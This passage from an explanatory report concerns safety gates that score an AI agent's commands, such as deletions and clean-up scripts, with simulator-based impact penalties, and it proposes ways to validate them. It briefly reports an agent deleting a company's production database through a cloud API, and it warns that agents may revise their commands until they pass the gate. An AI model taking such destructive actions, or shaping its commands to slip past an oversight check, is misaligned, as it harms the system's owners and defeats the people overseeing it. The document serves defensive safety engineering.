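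This training addresses omissions more directly than anything else tested. Before making a change, the trained agent listed 49.9% of the components that would break in a set of software libraries, up from 27.6% without the training. Because it still missed about half, an impact penalty with one goal for each component would be about half its true value. That would still stop a change that broke many components, but might not stop one that broke a single important component.

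Developers can execute fewer changes if they choose them selectively. With 100 executed changes, the model scored 0.529 when Su and colleagues chose unfamiliar changes on which earlier predictions disagreed with each other or with the graph, and 0.399 when they chose at random. With 360 changes, however, agents trained on random choices performed at least as well as those trained on targeted ones.

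### Supplying the missing state

Many failures of the clean-up script depend on facts that a program can look up. Before the command is scored, the program can print the path variable, follow symbolic links to their destinations, list the files, check permissions, and read the database's cascade rules. If the variable is empty, the program can include that fact in the simulator's input, so the simulator doesn't have to infer it.

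The check has to run inside the script, just before the deletion, because a variable can have one value in the agent's shell and another in the script. If a developer writes `"${CACHE_DIR:?}/"*` instead of `"$CACHE_DIR/"*`, the shell does the check itself and stops the script with an error when the variable is empty or missing. The failure then changes nothing, and the true expected penalty drops from 0.0395 to 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. Where a repair like this exists, it takes much less work than improving the prediction.

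More information can also make predictions worse if it doesn't fit within the simulator's input limit. When Su and colleagues added deployment settings and other facts about the running system, F1 fell at the normal limit. Doubling the limit raised F1 from 0.469 to 0.592, above the score with the smaller description. A complete listing of a large server would exceed any such limit, so a person or program has to choose what to include. A simulator can also misread a prompt that contains everything relevant, as the models in EnvSimBench did.

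Some facts will remain unknown, and a set of simulated outcomes represents that uncertainty poorly. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car about to change lanes without having checked its blind spot. Several simulated lane changes may all go well because the simulator happens to generate an empty lane each time. If the outcomes do vary, the agent can't tell whether the cause is uncertainty about the present or chance in what follows. The paper's method therefore lets the agent query the simulator directly about what is known of the present, so that it can check before acting.

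In one of Kumar and colleagues' text games, an agent searches a house for objects. The simulator starts by giving each container the same probability of holding the object. If the agent opens a drawer and the object isn't there, the drawer's probability drops to zero and the others rise in proportion, so they still add up to 1. Kumar and colleagues report that agents performed better when they had access to these probabilities. The researchers wrote each game's rules by hand, so the result doesn't show that a simulator could learn accurate probabilities for the state of a server.

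The same procedure could help with assumed recovery. Suppose a backup may be in any of four places or may not exist, and each of the five possibilities has a probability of 20%. If the agent finds nothing in two of the places, each remaining possibility, including "no backup", rises to about 33%. But if the designer forgot to include "no backup", the simulator would assign a probability of 100% to the fourth place after the agent found the other three empty. Kumar and colleagues didn't face this problem because the objects in the game always exist, but the designer of a simulated server has to include the possibility that a backup doesn't.

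A simulator can also return an error instead of predicting a result. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulator from recorded replies of real software tools. If a new call is identical to a recorded one, the simulator returns the recorded reply. If the two calls are similar, a language model checks whether the recorded reply still fits or a small difference requires a new one. If the call differs in meaning from every similar recording, the simulator returns an error.

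Of 124,765 calls, just over half received a recorded reply, 13.8% a generated one, and 34.7% an error. Lu and colleagues could accept so many errors because they had built each task from a recorded run, so a call unlike any in the recordings was unlikely to be necessary. But an agent on a live server may have good reason to run an unusual command. If a similar share of its commands got no prediction, a person might have to review a third of them. Firefly also includes only tools that need no login and keep no state between calls, so its results don't cover commands such as deletions.

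A designer who adopts this idea has to distinguish "no prediction available" from "the command would fail". Firefly gives the agent a tool error when it has no suitable recording. If an impact calculation treated that error as a refusal by the real tool, it would assign an unfamiliar deletion a penalty of zero, the best possible score.

### Scoring cautiously

If the probability of failure remains uncertain, the designer can use a high estimate. For the clean-up command, suppose the evidence can't rule out a failure rate of up to 10%. The score at that upper bound is

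0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069

and a threshold of 0.03 now stops the command, as the true penalty of 0.0395 would. This works even if the simulator itself gives failure no probability at all, provided that the designer already has a figure for how much damage the failure would do.

Suppose another clean-up script sets its path on the line above the deletion, so the variable can't be empty and the true penalty is 0.01. If the 10% bound applies to clean-up scripts in general, this script also scores 0.069 and the gate blocks it too. Raising the threshold to 0.07 would let both scripts run. To allow this script and still block the other, the designer has to find out more about them.

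Records of real runs can lower the bound. If n comparable runs contain no failure, the designer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no real run fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate falls below 10% after 29 runs, but it takes 87 to get below the 3.4% required for the clean-up script to pass. Simulated runs can't replace real ones, because they only measure how often the simulator predicts failure.

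Another approach is to run the simulator several times and use the worst result. The next table compares this with the ordinary average for the clean-up script, using 100 predictions and a threshold of 0.03.

| Simulator's probability of failure | Chance that the average stops the command | Chance that the worst prediction stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 99% |
| 1% | 2% | 63% |
| 0.1% | practically 0% | 10% |
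| 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, where the real chance is 5% and the simulator underestimates it, using the worst prediction makes a large difference. But if the simulator wrongly predicts a disaster in 1% of its predictions for a harmless command, the same rule will block that command 63% of the time. The rule becomes stricter as the number of predictions grows. With 1,000 predictions, a failure with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each one blocks the command 63% of the time.

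Averaging the worst 5% of predictions reduces this dependence on the number of runs. In the last example, the designer would average the worst 50 predictions out of 1,000. One failure among them gives a score of about 0.022, which passes, and two give 0.034, which doesn't, so this method stops the command 26% of the time instead of 63%. Neither method helps with the bottom row of the table, because if the simulator never predicts the wiped disk, even its worst prediction is an ordinary clean-up.

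Cautious scoring can also reduce the advantage that unfamiliar commands get from noisy scores. In the earlier example, a private script passed the threshold 16% of the time, while a less harmful but familiar command passed 2.3% of the time. If the designer adds half of each command's error standard deviation to its score, these rates fall to 6.7% and 0.6%. But a harmless private script with a true penalty of 0.01 and the same large error then passes 57% of the time instead of 75%.

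MLE-World has a search method that gives a bonus to programs whose outcomes are uncertain. This is reasonable when trying a doubtful program uses only computing time and may reveal a good one. A designer who reused the method to choose commands for a live server would have to replace the bonus with a penalty.

Recovery needs its own cautious rule, such as counting a deletion as permanent unless somebody has recently tested the backup. In the five-step recovery, this would raise the calculated loss from 0.14 to 1, although the true loss is 0.67. The estimate would still be wrong, but the error would restrict the agent instead of allowing damage. The rule would also give the company a reason to test its backups.

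### Running the command in a copy

A designer can avoid many of these guesses by running the command somewhere else first. One way is to make two copies of the machine, run the command in one, and compare it with the idle copy. The differences show which files disappeared, which services stopped and which database rows changed, including changes that the command didn't print. The designer can then try to restore the lost data in the changed copy instead of assuming it can be restored.

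Running the clean-up script on a copy with the same empty variable would delete the copy's files and expose the problem at once, so nobody would need to estimate how many other machines have an empty variable. But if the variable is empty only when a network request fails, and say 5% of requests fail, a single trial would miss the problem 95% of the time.

Some tools let an agent preview an action's effects with less work. `git clean -n` lists the files the command would delete without deleting them. Such a dry run is only as complete as its programmer made it, and plain `rm` doesn't have one. In a database such as PostgreSQL, an agent can start a transaction, delete a customer, count the orders the cascade removed, and roll everything back. While the transaction is open, its locks can delay other users. If the deletion triggers a message to an outside service, the rollback won't recall the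 message.

Remote services are the hardest part of testing an action on a copy. The agent in the PocketOS case deleted the database by calling its cloud provider. If the company had first tried the call from a copy of its machine with working credentials, the provider would have deleted the real database. Without credentials, the call would have failed and looked harmless. A useful test would also need a copy of the provider's storage, or at least a trial mode from the provider. Similarly, if the copy connects to the user's real external disk, a test of Steam's faulty script could erase the real backups.

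A copy also omits what other people do on the real system. Customers may place orders after the company makes the copy but before the agent runs the command, and two employees may be editing the same file. Delayed effects take longer to check. To see whether tonight's backup still works, the designer has to keep both copies running until tonight or move their clocks forward, which can cause other failures, such as expired certificates.

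Copies take time and computing power, but prediction can also use a lot of computing power, as the number of tokens used by Zhao and colleagues' gate showed. Even real results clearly made only one of their three agents safer.

Su and colleagues compared predictions with real checks in a test where an agent could update components before a change broke them. Each plan started with 1 point and lost points for broken components, updates and checks. Plans based on predictions alone scored 0.757. Checking every component raised the score to 0.826 when plans lost 0.01 points per check, and to 0.780 when they lost 0.02.

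A single trial run that revealed all the damage gave a score of 0.823 and cost 0.050. When the agent used its predictions to decide whether to do the trial run, the score was the same and the average cost fell to 0.010. So a simulator that is too inaccurate to replace a trial run may still be useful for deciding when to do one.

In Su and colleagues' main test, a broken component costs 0.25 and an update costs 0.05. If a check costs 0.01, it is worth making when the predicted chance of breakage is between 5% and 80%. Below that range, the check saves less on average than it costs. Above it, updating the component immediately costs less on average than checking first.

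Ko and colleagues similarly ran programs for real when the simulator had low confidence, which cut the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40% compared with running every selected program. But a confidence rule is a poor way to catch damage that the simulator has left out. If the simulator is 99% sure that a deletion removes only a cache, neither rule will trigger a test. A designer can require a test for every deletion, whatever the simulator predicts, and use the confidence rule only for commands that are easier to undo.

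### A validation test

All of these corrections would be easier to judge if somebody measured the error in the penalty itself. Su and colleagues' procedure provides most of the method, since it restores a system to a known state, checks that it is healthy, makes one change and records the damage. A test for impact scores could extend it as follows:

1. Choose commands and machines that the simulator has not seen in training, including ordinary commands, silent deletions, private scripts and commands that fail halfway.
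2. Start two disposable copies of the machine, run the command in one, leave the other idle, and let both continue for a day.
3. Repeat this with fresh copies, varying hidden facts such as an empty variable as often as they vary in real use.
4. From each final state, try to achieve the same fixed set of goals, such as restoring a file or installing an update, and use the results to compute both the relative reachability penalty and the attainable-utility penalty.
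5. Give the simulator only the information it would have before a real command, compute both penalties from its predictions, and subtract the real penalty from the simulated one.

The sign of the result matters most. A negative error means that the simulator has understated the impact. An average over all commands can hide this, as in the following invented results for 100 commands:

| What really happened | Commands | Average signed error |
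|---|---|---|
| The command succeeded without serious loss | 90 | +0.02 |
| The command failed without serious loss | 5 | +0.04 |
| The command destroyed something | 5 | −0.40 |
| All commands | 100 | 0.00 |

The simulator appears unbiased overall but greatly understates the damage in every group of runs that a designer most wants to catch. Runs must be grouped by what really happened, because a simulator that misses a failure would put the run in the wrong group. With enough runs, the destructive group should also be split by whether the command reported success or failure. The reported successes test whether the simulator omits side effects, and the reported failures test whether it misses damage done before a command stopped.

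To find the source of an error, a researcher can replace the simulator's predictions with real results one at a time. If the penalty becomes accurate once it uses the real state after the action, the simulator probably missed a change. If it becomes accurate only with real recovery results, the simulator overestimated how easy recovery would be. Errors in the prediction for doing nothing would show up the same way.

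The real penalties would have errors too. Reachability assumes the best possible policy, so one agent's failure to restore a file doesn't show that the file can't be restored. Skilled administrators or tested recovery scripts would come closer to the best policy, but they would be more expensive.

The test is large but feasible. If signed errors for destructive commands have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 140 such commands are enough to estimate their average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. With ten goals and two copies for each command, the test requires 2,800 attempts at goals, or 56,000 if the researcher repeats each attempt 20 times to account for chance. Ko and colleagues' training set came from many more runs, although most of those runs were probably simpler to set up.

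A fixed list of commands would still miss the effect of selection. The researcher should also run an agent inside the disposable machines with the gate on, let it revise its commands until they pass, and report the signed error for the commands the gate allowed.
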